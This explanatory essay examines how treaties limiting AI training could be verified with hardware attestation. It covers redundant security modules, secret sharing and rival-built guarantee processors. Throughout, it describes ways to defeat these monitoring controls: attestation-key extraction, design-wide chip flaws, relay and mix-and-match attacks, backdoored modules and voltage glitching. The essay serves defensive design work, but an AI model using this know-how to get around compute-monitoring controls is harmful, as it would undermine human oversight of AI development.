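# Requiring two independently designed security modules to verify AI treaties

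## What is a root of trust, and what does a treaty lose when one is broken?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to check that the states that sign it comply. If it capped the size of training runs, for example, each state would want evidence that its rivals were staying under the cap, but none would want to hand over its models and code as proof. Some proposals would get this evidence from the chips. Frontier AI development uses thousands of specialised processors at a time, and security hardware in or next to them could issue signed reports of what they computed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists this chip-based reporting as one of ten methods, along with satellite images, whistleblowers, inspections and other checks from outside the chip.

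A report of this kind is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it, and researchers have broken such hardware many times. Some designers therefore suggest accepting a report only when two security modules, built by separate teams to different designs, both support it. Whether a treaty should require this depends on what a single module does and what the treaty loses when that module fails.

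### Roots of trust, enclaves and attestation

A root of trust is the component whose correct behaviour the rest of a device's security depends on. It is usually a small piece of hardware that holds a secret key. The glossary entry *roots of trust*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term both as highly reliable components that perform critical security functions and as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." The second definition is more useful for treaties because nothing else in the device checks the root. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, similarly uses the term for components that somebody has to vouch for because the device produces no evidence about them.

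An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual design, in which an encryption engine encrypts data before sending it to main memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. Someone who controls the operating system should then be unable to read the data.

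An attestation is a statement, signed by a security module, about which code or configuration a device is running. The module signs it with a secret key called the attestation key.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For a claim about an AI chip, it would include the root of trust, the start-up code, the measurement firmware and, in most designs, the memory encryption. "Trusted" here means only that the claim depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. Birkholz and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, which is a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality the system may or may not have.

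### One attestation, step by step

Take a claim that a treaty might require: "this chip ran only the declared training job." The state that holds the chip and makes the claim is the prover. The party that checks it, perhaps a rival state or an international agency, is the verifier. A single attestation goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number and sends it to the chip.
2. The security module measures the running code. That is, it computes a short fingerprint which comes out differently if anyone has changed even one bit of the code.
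3. The module signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks that the number is the one it sent, that the fingerprint matches the approved software, and that the signature fits a public key for which the chip's maker has issued a certificate.

The random number stops the prover from replaying an old report. But as Birkholz and colleagues note, it shows only that the module signed the report after the verifier chose the number. The module may have taken the measurement long before, for instance when the machine started up.

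The certificate in the last step usually sits at the end of a chain. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the processor maker AMD's enclave technology, describes three levels. AMD keeps a root key in protected hardware and uses it only to sign one key for each family of processors. The family key signs a certificate for each chip. The chip derives its own key from secrets fused into the silicon at the factory, and signs the report with that key. So the verifier needs only AMD's root key in advance, and every report it accepts depends on AMD having run this chain properly.

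The four steps don't fully establish the claim. They show which code the module measured, but the word "only" covers everything the chip did for months. Proposals close this gap by having the measured code keep records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that trusted processors issue signed "receipts" stating which data went into a computation and what came out. Devices can combine these receipts. If three devices report how many arithmetic operations each contributed to a model, another receipt can state the total, or only that the total is below the treaty's limit, which keeps the exact figure secret.

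Receipts can also support a claim that no large secret training run took place. If they account for nearly all of a data centre's computing capacity, too little is left for such a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar system of signed certificates, and adds that the chip must be unable to start without the approved software. Otherwise the prover could leave out the jobs it wanted to hide.

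The verifier believes the receipts because it believes the record-keeping code was running. It believes the code was running because of a signature made with a key inside a machine it does not control.

### Why a treaty is harder than a cloud

Enclaves are mainly used in commercial data centres, where they are meant to let customers rent a machine without having to trust the company that owns it. But *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that current cloud enclaves rely on implicit trust in the provider, so customers still depend on its good behaviour.

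That matters because of physical attacks. *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that equipment costing under a thousand dollars can extract attestation keys from current enclaves if the attacker can reach the machine and tap the connection to its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better, since somebody has to install the device by hand. Guards are a decent safeguard for a bank renting servers, but a weaker one under a treaty, where they work for the prover.

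*Attestable Audit* recommends putting the machine with a neutral third party that has no reason to attack either side, such as a suitable cloud company. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) assumes that, for international agreements, there may be no organisation that every party would trust with a deep view into its AI programme. Hardware is supposed to fill that role, so it must resist attack for years in the prover's own building.

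The prover is also a more capable attacker than most security products are designed to resist. Petrie and Aarne treat a state under verification as a covert adversary, one that cheats if it thinks it can avoid detection. They expect that hundreds of specialists could be involved in the cheating. For comparison, they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped a company cheat a domestic regulator. If a state openly set out to defeat devices that enforce rules on its chips, they think it might assign thousands of experts to the work.

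Worse, the prover may have helped to build the hardware. A state that takes part in the design could steer the casing towards a weakness to one particular kind of laser attack, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could confidently rule out such flaws. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, nothing in the design of attestation stops a chip's manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing valid attestations for a fake enclave. This is a bigger risk for a treaty than for a commercial customer, because the manufacturer's home country is quite likely to be one of the parties.

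Unlike an ordinary thief, however, the prover has to cheat at scale and in secret. Baker and colleagues are concerned with computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and a state hiding that much work must get past inspectors and foreign intelligence services as well as the hardware. Petrie and Aarne therefore require only that getting round the system cost most actors more than they would gain, not that the system be unbreakable. By that standard, the cost of an attack per chip is very important.

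### A guarantee processor in a sealed casing

The best-developed design for this setting is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues would place each AI chip, along with its memory, inside a secure enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor. (The enclosure is a physical casing. It is easy to confuse with an enclave, which is a region inside a processor.)

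The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything the chip communicates with. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against agreed rules, and encrypt and sign what leaves. The enclosure protects both chips. If its sensors detect tampering, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both, including the key that signs claims. It can optionally destroy the AI chip as well, by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

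How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the device is used for. Petrie and Aarne argue that for checking past use, tampering only needs to leave visible traces, so that nobody could open many devices without an inspector noticing. The self-destruct mechanism is needed when the device must enforce rules on future use, because a state that no longer cares about detection could otherwise break open the enclosure and ignore the rules.

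A verifier who trusts a separate guarantee processor needs to trust much less about the AI chip beside it, so the trusted computing base is smaller. An AI chip is very large, proprietary and built for speed, and its designers have commercial reasons to ship it before anyone has finished looking for vulnerabilities. A guarantee processor can be small and slow, and its designers can publish the whole design for the other side to inspect.

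The design still has a root of trust, but moves it into the guarantee processor and the casing around it. The casing looks like the weaker of the two. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating under the US certification scheme for tamper-responding hardware, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though an older IBM device had been broken. They still conclude that state attackers can likely compromise the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

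### What one break yields

A prover that extracts the attestation key from one chip can copy the key to an ordinary computer, wait for the verifier's random number, and sign a statement that the approved software is running and the declared job is under way. Every check in the fourth step passes. A digital signature doesn't show where it was made, so the prover can use the key to vouch for a machine that the verifier has never seen, or for one that doesn't exist. Meanwhile, the prover can use the real chip for something else.

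How much a prover can fake with a stolen key depends on what records the verifier keeps. Birkholz and colleagues warn against treating all of a manufacturer's devices alike when deciding which to authorise, because a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, even if others are healthy. A treaty verifier could similarly keep a register of chips and their public keys, so that one stolen key would let the prover lie about only one known chip. If the prover used that key to sign for more work than one chip can do, the verifier would have reason to be suspicious.

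Losing one chip is tolerable when a violation needs thousands, but the damage can spread. Each receipt builds on earlier ones, so a false receipt near the start of a training run would falsify every total that later devices derive from it. Petrie and Aarne also sketch a scheme for encrypted links between devices in which each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, so anyone who compromises one recipient could forge traffic from the devices that send to it. They suggest extra signatures to limit the damage.

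A design flaw is more serious than the compromise of a single chip, because the same method works on every chip of that type. *AMD SEV-SNP* reports a case from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. Using only software, researchers combined a flaw in the start-up code with missing write protection on the fuses to extract the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With the seed, an attacker can forge reports showing any firmware version, including patched ones. Each Milan chip has its own secrets, but this gave little protection because the attacker could repeat the procedure on other chips. AMD patched the vulnerability that allowed the extraction.

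Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers can repair some firmware flaws after a chip is made but typically cannot repair hardware flaws. Replacing the chips could be expensive. For example, they calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Vulnerabilities are not rare, either. They cite Intel's count of 55 found during 2024 in the enclave and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and AMD.

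Many real attacks fall between those that break a single chip and those that break every chip of a given design. *TEE Anchor* traces two physical attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the way current enclaves encrypt memory. Until the encryption key changes, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted output. Every processor built this way has the weakness, and removing it means changing the processor's encryption hardware. But someone still has to fit a device to each machine. In a guarded commercial data centre, the difficulty of doing so provides most of the protection. A state can assign staff to do it on its own machines, limited mainly by the risk that an inspector or an insider notices.

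Losing the manufacturer's keys would do the most damage. Anyone who controlled the key for a processor family could issue certificates for chips that were never made, and only a verifier with an independent register of real chips would detect the fakes.

A design-wide break also casts doubt on past reports. Forged reports look identical to true ones, so when the verifier learns of a flaw, it has to ask how long the prover has known about it and may have to discard every report made since the chips went into service. Even provers that kept the treaty can no longer prove that their reports were true.

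### The case for a second module, and two doubts

If the verifier accepts a report only when two independently designed modules both support it, a key stolen from one is not enough to forge a report. Neither is a design-wide flaw that affects only one of the designs. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results on the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version in which two rival blocs each design and make one of the processors.

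That last condition may fail. Separate teams can make the same mistake or copy the same standard technique, and there is a precedent in the memory-encryption weakness, which current enclaves generally share. Two modules on one AI chip would also probably share a casing and a power supply, in a building the prover owns. An attack on any of these might defeat both modules at once.

The other doubt is cost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that redundancy would raise costs "somewhat" and expresses hope that the security hardware will stay cheap relative to the AI chip it guards. A second design also needs its own engineers, audits and supply chain, and the treaty's parties would have to pay for those before they knew whether the two designs fail independently.

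## How can two roots of trust be combined, and what does each combination protect?

Adding a second security module can make a report harder or easier to forge, depending on what the verifier requires from each module. Protected AI servers already have two modules, one in the main processor and one in the graphics chip (GPU) that does most of the AI work, but this pair doesn't give the protection that a second module should provide for a treaty.

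### Chaining and redundancy

According to *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters of servers, Nvidia's GPUs can use their protected mode only alongside a processor that has its own enclave. The processor then serves as the anchor for attestation. The GPU still has its own key, and according to *EnclaveX* (2026), it produces and signs a report that includes the verifier's random number. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a process in which the verifier checks both the processor's report and the GPU's, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the whole chain passes.

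The verifier receives signatures from two companies, but each signature covers a different part of the claim. This differs from a two-of-two rule, where both modules must support the same report. The processor's report covers the software that sends work to the GPU, while the GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware and settings. A prover that can forge the processor's report can send undeclared training jobs to a genuine GPU. A prover that can forge the GPU's report can pair a genuine processor with a GPU it has altered. In a chain like this, the claim fails if either module fails, so using two modules can be less secure than using one.

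With redundancy, both modules check the same claim separately, so under a two-of-two rule a forger has to break both.

Suppose each module has a 10% chance of being broken during the treaty's life, and that one break doesn't make the other more likely. A chain of two then fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A forger defeats the two-of-two rule with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The 1% figure depends heavily on the breaks being independent. If the same flaw always broke both modules, it would be 10%, the same as for one module.

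The security firm Distrust applies the two-of-two idea in its design for EnclaveOS, an operating system for high-security servers. Distrust plans to support several attestation technologies on each machine and advises assuming compromise unless they all attest to the same running software. So far the prototype works only with Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so nobody has tested the rule in EnclaveOS yet.

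### What each rule protects

A verifier could also accept a report if either of two modules supports it, or install three modules and require any two to agree. The table compares these rules. A "break" means an attacker controls the module or has its keys, and a "failure" includes ordinary faults.

| Rule | Breaks needed to forge a report | Breaks needed to leak a secret that every module sees | Failures needed to stop the system |
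|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-of-two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One-of-two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-of-three | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If there are *n* modules and the verifier requires *m* of them to agree, an attacker must compromise *m* modules to forge a report, and the system stops if *n* − *m* + 1 modules fail. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1. With two modules the total is three, so a designer can make forgery harder or stoppages rarer, but needs a third module to do both.

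A one-of-two rule, which accepts proof from either module, is a poor choice for a treaty because a forger can attack whichever module is weaker. It makes more sense when the concern is downtime. *Teamwork Makes TEE Work* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier scheme called MATEE, which gives Intel's SGX enclaves a backup attestation key in a separate chip. If a verifier accepts either key, attestation can continue after a fault, but a forger also has a second target.

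Two-of-three is more attractive, and it also shows which module disagrees with the others. But it gives a forger three pairs of modules to choose from. If each module has the same 10% chance of being broken, the chance that at least two of the three are broken is 2.8%, compared with a 1% chance that both are broken in two-of-two.

Under two-of-two, a fault in either module stops valid reports, so stoppages are more likely than with one module. The treaty must specify whether the chip has to shut down when this happens. Requiring a shutdown means that a harmless fault in one module idles expensive hardware, but letting the chip keep running allows the prover to disable a module whenever it wants to hide something and claim that it failed.

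The middle column is the same for every rule because a module that checks a training job may need to read the data or the model, and an attacker who breaks any module can read whatever that module reads. Distrust acknowledges that using several technologies protects against false reports but doesn't keep data confidential once a processor holding it is compromised. Under a treaty, the prover bears most of this risk, since the secrets are its own and a rival may have designed the second module. The prover could reasonably object that adding a module to reassure the verifier doubles the number of places from which its models could leak.

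### Splitting a secret between modules

Secret sharing removes part of this problem. The designer splits the key into shares that reveal nothing on their own, and gives each module a share instead of the same key.

A system can split a secret key between two modules so that an attacker has to break both to get it. If the key is the digit 7, module A gets a random digit, say 9, and module B gets the digit that makes the sum end in 7, which is 8 because 9 + 8 = 17. Someone who steals A's share learns nothing about the key, because B's share could be any digit from 0 to 9, and each would give a different key. Real systems do the same with numbers hundreds of bits long.

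The cost is that losing either share destroys the secret. A version due to the cryptographer Adi Shamir allows for spares. Draw a straight line whose height at position 0 is the secret, 7, and which rises by a random amount at each step, say 2. The three shares are its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 11 and 13. Any two of them fix the line and therefore the secret. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one share isn't enough. (Practical versions use remainders, as in the first example, so that one share doesn't even make some secrets likelier than others.)

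*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies secret sharing to enclaves of different makes, as the messaging service Signal already does for account recovery. Its prototype runs on two Intel technologies and one from the Chinese company Hygon. Because an attacker could break one kind of enclave this year and another the next, collecting shares from each, the system refreshes the shares periodically. In the first example, the modules could add 5 to A's share and subtract 5 from B's, giving 4 and 3. The secret is still 7, but A's old share and B's new one add up to 12, which gives the wrong digit. Refreshing protects the secret only if it happens before the attacker has enough current shares.

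The modules can each hold part of a signing key in the same way, so that both are needed to produce a signature. The verifier would then check one signature instead of two.

Secret sharing is much less useful for protecting the data in a training run. Modules can compute on shares without combining them, and Xu and colleagues' design supports this. Each module can add its shares locally, but multiplication takes several rounds of messages, and AI training consists largely of multiplication. Xu and colleagues report an overhead below 18% compared with an ordinary system for computing on shares, which is itself far slower than computing on plain data. For a treaty, secret sharing can protect the keys to stored models and logs, but it can't hide data from a module that has to inspect training at full speed.

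### Two honest reports from different machines

The two-of-two rule assumes that both reports describe the same device. Suppose a prover has two AI chips, each with a module A and a module B, and has learned to break A. It runs the declared job on chip 1 and a secret job on chip 2. When the verifier asks about chip 2, the prover forges A's report and forwards the request for B's report to chip 1. Module B on chip 1 is working properly and reports the declared job. The verifier receives two valid reports that agree, even though the prover broke only one design.

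Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) call this a mix-and-match attack in *Proof of Cloud*. They study it in cloud computing, where the second report comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records the software a computer started with. The attacker runs an enclave on a machine it controls and relays every request for a TPM report to an honest server in a trusted data centre.

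The simplest defence is for both modules to sign the same random number. This rules out old reports, but the prover can still forward the number to two different machines. Comparing the software fingerprints in the two reports doesn't identify the machine either. Rezabek and colleagues point out that machines running identical software produce identical fingerprints by design, and an AI data centre may have thousands of such machines.

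Having each module sign the other's public key is stronger. In the example above, module B on chip 1 would sign the key of module A on the same chip, and the verifier would see that a different module A had signed the other report. Rezabek and colleagues include a fingerprint of the TPM-side key in the enclave's report, and lock that key so it works only if the host machine started with approved software. Under a treaty, each module has to sign the other's key, because a prover that controls a broken module can make it sign any key.

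Each module also needs its partner's key. If the key arrives over a wire that the prover controls, the prover can substitute another, so the parties would have to supervise the pairing, perhaps at the factory. *TEE Anchor* notes that attestation keys change with every security update, and so ties its certificates to each processor's unique ID instead. The manufacturer's certificate links the current key to that ID, so a key stolen from one processor can't pass for another's. A treaty verifier's register of chips could list these IDs in pairs, so that the prover couldn't pass off one honest pair's attestations as those of a whole room of chips.

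A register of machines is only as reliable as the inspections behind it. *TEE Anchor* lets an organisation vouch for its own machines, which is little use when the organisation is the prover. The paper contrasts this approach with the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a shared registry for participants who distrust each other. Alliance members physically witness a machine or use other costly checks before registering it, and each addition needs a majority vote. This process is closer to what treaty parties would need, but it is much slower.

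A direct physical link between the modules makes it harder to replace one with a distant copy. But the link must also be secure, because a prover that can reach the wire can cut it and attach a relay. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the hardware because a reputable cloud company is guarding it. For machines elsewhere, they suggest that a trusted authority could certify the hardware using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. The evidence that the two modules are together then depends on the enclosure they share.

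Finally, the verifier could reject replies that take too long, because the request may have gone to another site. This is difficult with slow modules. *TEE Anchor* cites about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM to produce a report. A variation of only 1% in that time could hide a detour through optical fibre to a machine some 550 kilometres away. Rezabek and colleagues also note that network noise makes location checks based on delay inaccurate. A fast dedicated circuit could detect far shorter detours, but it would have to detect a delay of about ten nanoseconds to tell a chip from its neighbour a metre away.

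The most convincing arrangement combines several of these measures. The parties pair the modules under supervision and seal each pair in one enclosure, and a register records the pairs. In each report, both modules sign the verifier's random number and each other's keys. Timing is at best an extra check.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Binding also fails in products already in use. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate that identifies it. In the two versions of attested TLS that the paper examines, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard, the server sends the user's computer an attestation instead. The attestation identifies the software running on the server, but not the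 machine running it.

An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave. According to the analysis, someone who has compromised a single enclave could use it to undermine every such connection.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe relay attacks, a related problem that remains after developers prevent diversion. In a relay attack, the user's computer accepts an attestation from a machine other than the one it is connected to. They examined seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection during setup, using values such as random numbers and the server's public key. They proved that all seven were insecure using ProVerif, a program for analysing security protocols. One resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

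They argue that preventing relays requires a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection, and recommend attesting after the connection is established. Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on that approach in slides from March. At least one company, Privasys, switched to it in September.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous these attacks are. *TEE Anchor* argues that diversion matters only if the connection ends at a machine that the attacker can physically tamper with, since otherwise another enclave running the same approved software is just as trustworthy. It makes a similar argument about relays, which require a leaked key in well-built systems, because it assumes that leaking a key takes a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues respond in part by pointing out that software can generate predictable keys if its random numbers are poor.

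The argument in *TEE Anchor* gives little assurance for a treaty, because the prover has physical access to all its machines. A cloud customer also may not care which of two identical enclaves does its work, but a treaty verifier does. If an uncompromised chip can respond to the verifier's checks on behalf of a different chip, the prover can use that second chip to break the treaty.

### Adding a Trusted Platform Module

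Some developers have already added a second root of trust to the one that the processor's maker supplies. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, published a design that combines the maker's attestation with a TPM. It works in three stages:

1. When the operator registers a server, its TPM generates a key that never leaves the chip. A certificate authority, which need not be the processor's maker, certifies that key.
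2. Each time a protected virtual machine starts, a virtual TPM starts inside it. This is a program that does a TPM's job for one virtual machine. It has its own key, which the physical TPM and the authority certify.
3. The virtual TPM measures the software and signs a report. The verifier follows the certificates from the authority to the physical TPM to the virtual one, compares the measurements with the approved software, and can check the processor's own attestation as well.

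The first version is in production on Hygon processors, and support for AMD and Intel is under development. The design is attractive for a treaty because a rival state or an international agency could run the certificate authority, so the verifier wouldn't have to rely on the processor's maker alone. TPMs are also cheap and standardised.

The design has a weakness as a two-of-two scheme, however. Although the second signature traces back to a separate chip, the virtual TPM and its key are inside the protected virtual machine. An attacker who can read the enclave's memory could steal that key and sign false reports with it. Some physical attacks on memory also expose the processor's attestation key, which would let an attacker forge both reports with a single attack.

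The bare-metal version of *Proof of Cloud*, in which a customer rents a whole server, separates the two roots of trust better. The virtual TPM runs on the host, outside the enclave, and the physical TPM ties its key to the software the host booted. The enclave and the virtual TPM keep overlapping records of how the virtual machine booted, so the verifier can compare them. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Intel machines in Google's cloud and proved that it resists malicious host software, provided the processor and TPM are genuine and nobody tampers with the hardware. If the link to the TPM breaks, the verifier still has the ordinary enclave attestation.

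*TEE Anchor* objects that a TPM adds its own vulnerabilities, citing TPM-Fail, an attack that undermined TPM attestation without physical access. Under a strict two-of-two rule, such an attack would be tolerable because the forger would still have to break the enclave. In *Proof of Cloud*, however, the evidence of the machine's location comes from the TPM, so an attacker who breaks the TPM can fake the location without breaking the enclave.

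A TPM also does little to verify that an AI chip ran only the declared job. It can confirm what software the server started with, but it doesn't monitor the chip's calculations.

### JANUS

Zhang and colleagues' JANUS scheme uses a physically unclonable function (PUF) as its second root of trust. A PUF is a circuit on the chip whose response to an input depends on tiny accidents of manufacturing. Two circuits made to the same design give different outputs, and even the manufacturer can't predict them.

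Before JANUS goes into service, a trusted manager registers each device. The device feeds the fingerprint of its approved software into the PUF, and the manager stores a hash of the output on a blockchain, which lets others check the output without revealing it. To start an attestation, the verifier sends the device an encrypted challenge. The enclave measures its software, passes the fingerprint through the PUF and signs the output with its usual attestation key. The verifier then checks the signature and confirms that the output matches the registered hash.

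Someone who steals the attestation key still lacks the PUF. Cutting the chip open to read its keys would damage the PUF and change its outputs, according to Zhang and colleagues. The PUF also gives JANUS a good way to show that two enclaves are on the same device, since both can prove they have access to it. In tests, the exchange took about 5 milliseconds of computing on a server and 510 on a small circuit board. The prototype's PUF was on a separate board connected to the server, but the design assumes that future processors will have one built in.

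A treaty verifier has to worry about who makes the PUF. A manufacturer can't predict the outputs of a real PUF, but it could secretly substitute an ordinary circuit whose key it knows. The verifier would have to inspect the hardware to rule this out.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the PUF can't measure software by itself if the enclave fails. It processes whatever fingerprint the enclave supplies. An attacker who controls the enclave on the original device could submit the approved fingerprint while running other software, and the PUF would return the registered output. JANUS thus makes a stolen key much less useful away from its chip, but it doesn't give the verifier an independent check on what the chip is doing. The second module would have to observe the chip's work independently to provide that check.

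## What would two rival-built modules on one AI chip look like?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a second module that independently monitors the chip's work. Two blocs of states that distrust each other would each design and make a guarantee processor to a shared specification. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through both processors, and the device could lock itself if their outputs differed.

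The proposal is meant for rivals that can't cooperate closely. If they could, they might vet an existing processor together, or design a new one and justify each choice to the other side. In the two-bloc version, each side can trust the device without trusting all of its parts. Petrie and Aarne liken running several makers' processors side by side to lock-step, a safety-engineering technique in which processors run the same instructions and a circuit compares the results to catch faults. In this proposal, the comparison also has to catch cheating by the processors' makers.

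How much a bloc gains from having two modules depends on who holds the chip. Suppose the chip is in bloc A's data centre and bloc B is the verifier. Bloc B has to assume that bloc A can make module A report whatever it likes, so bloc B can rely only on module B. In the earlier illustration, a forger had a 10% chance of breaking each module and so a 1% chance of breaking both. If bloc A already controls module A, bloc A's chance of forging a report is 10%, the same as with one module.

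Module A is there mainly for A's benefit. Without it, B would be asking A to put a rival's processor on the only route in and out of its most valuable chips, and A would presumably refuse. Between the two blocs, then, adding module A makes module B acceptable to A but doesn't make forgery harder. Only a prover outside both blocs would have to break both modules for a forgery.

### One request through the device

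The proposal leaves integration details out of scope, so this example describes one plausible design. B wants a report on what a chip in A's data centre did last week.

1. B's request, which includes a fresh random number, arrives at the device's only port. A splitter copies it to both modules.
2. Each module consults its own log. The logs should agree, because the same data and instructions passed through both modules.
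3. Each module writes a report in a fixed format and passes it to the comparator, the part that checks whether the modules agree and acts when they do not.
4. If the reports match bit for bit, each module signs the text with its own key, and the device sends out the text with both signatures.
5. B checks both signatures.

When both modules report accurately, B gets its report. Now suppose A ran an undeclared job and module A has a backdoor, a hidden weakness its maker put there on purpose. Module A reports the declared job, but module B reports what actually ran. The comparator finds the difference and locks the device, so B receives no report and has a reason to send inspectors.

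The backdoor could also be in module B, which might hide part of A's model in a report. Module A's version wouldn't contain the extra data, so the comparator would stop the report. A two-of-two rule alone doesn't prevent such leaks.

But B could use its module more crudely, by making it give wrong answers that lock the device. Petrie and Aarne concede in a footnote that one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage a chip's use. B could set thousands of A's chips to lock on a date chosen years ahead, or when a particular number appears in a routine request. If both blocs use the device, each could disable the other's AI chips.

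To an outside observer, a harmless fault looks the same as a backdoor. If a stray particle flips a bit in module A's memory, its totals come out wrong and the device locks. Large data centres have so many ordinary failures that an occasional deliberate lock would be hard to pick out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate from Meta's records of training Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

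Designers could have both modules repeat the calculation before the device locks, since a random fault rarely happens twice. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a two-of-three rule, but that doesn't suit two rival blocs, because whichever bloc built two of the three processors would win every vote.

### Why honest modules might disagree

Two working modules could constantly fail a bit-for-bit comparison. Petrie and Aarne want each guarantee processor to have a reliable clock and a random number generator, and to draw a random key for encrypting the data it sends to other devices. Two modules would draw different keys and so encrypt the same data differently. If one module chose the key for both, its maker could make it pick keys the maker already knew, or hide a message in the choice of key.

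Cankaya and colleagues solve this problem for a related device with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's generator first commits to a number without revealing it. Then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. If one side commits to 1011 and the other to 0110, the device writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and gets 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because it had to commit before it saw the other's number. If either number is truly random, so is the result. The generators can do this in bulk ahead of time, so that traffic isn't delayed.

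The two blocs would need a similar agreement on clocks. Unless the specification says which clock applies, a licence that expires at midnight will briefly be valid on one module and expired on the other. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install a software update about every three months, and block the chip if they don't. The blocs would also need to release matching updates and switch over at the same moment, or every device could lock.

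Comparing everything also takes a lot of work if the modules sit close to the chip. Petrie and Aarne put the traffic between an Nvidia H100 and its memory at about 3 terabytes a second, compared with 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Comparing traffic at the network connection would be much easier, and they suggest that a modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor there.

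### The comparator

The two modules still share a comparator, a specification and an enclosure. The comparator can be a simple circuit, perhaps some logic gates and a switch, so both blocs could inspect it more easily than a processor. Inspection may still miss something. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviewed the ways to detect tampering in chip design and manufacture, and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

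If A rigs the comparator to treat every pair of outputs as a match, A gains very little when it comes to reports. B receives both signatures and can check that they cover the same text, and the rigged comparator can't make module B sign a false report.

A gains much more from rigging the comparator if the device also enforces rules. Module B might refuse to start a forbidden training run, but the rigged comparator would let the run start anyway. If B had rigged the comparator instead, module B could send A's models out unchecked. So the comparator is a single point of failure for blocking runs and preventing leaks, but not for reports, because the verifier can compare those on its own equipment. A treaty that only needs reports could avoid much of the problem.

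An attacker could also try to defeat the comparator's check by voltage glitching, even if the comparator hasn't been rigged. In the attack Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker disturbs a chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that a bad signature passes. The usual defence is to repeat important checks and look for inconsistencies.

The device could also have two comparators, one from each bloc, either of which could stop an output. A single rigged comparator then couldn't let a mismatch through. The drawback is one more part that can fail, or that its maker can use to stop the chip.

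Putting the two modules in series, so that traffic passes through one and then the other, would still require a comparator, because nothing else would check what the outer module added to outgoing traffic.

### Nested and exchanged enclosures

Anyone who can reach the comparator's wires can bypass it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that the comparator needs an enclosure that both sides trust, and suggests nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. A might know a secret way through its own enclosure, but it would still have to get through B's.

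This does remove one single point of failure, since a weakness known only to one maker no longer opens the device. Other weak points remain:

- Heat, power and data have to cross both casings. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, and Petrie and Aarne consider passing air through a metal-coated foam in the wall or running coolant pipes through it. With nested casings, both walls need such openings, and both makers may well protect them in the same way.
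- Someone has to put the modules and the comparator inside and close the inner casing. Both blocs would need to watch this happen, because neither can easily check the contents afterwards.
- Each casing has its own sensors and its own means of wiping the keys, so a false alarm in either one disables the device. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Each bloc would have to satisfy itself that the other hadn't hidden a radio receiver in its casing.

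Nesting therefore moves much of the risk from the casing itself to its openings and to the factory where the parts come together.

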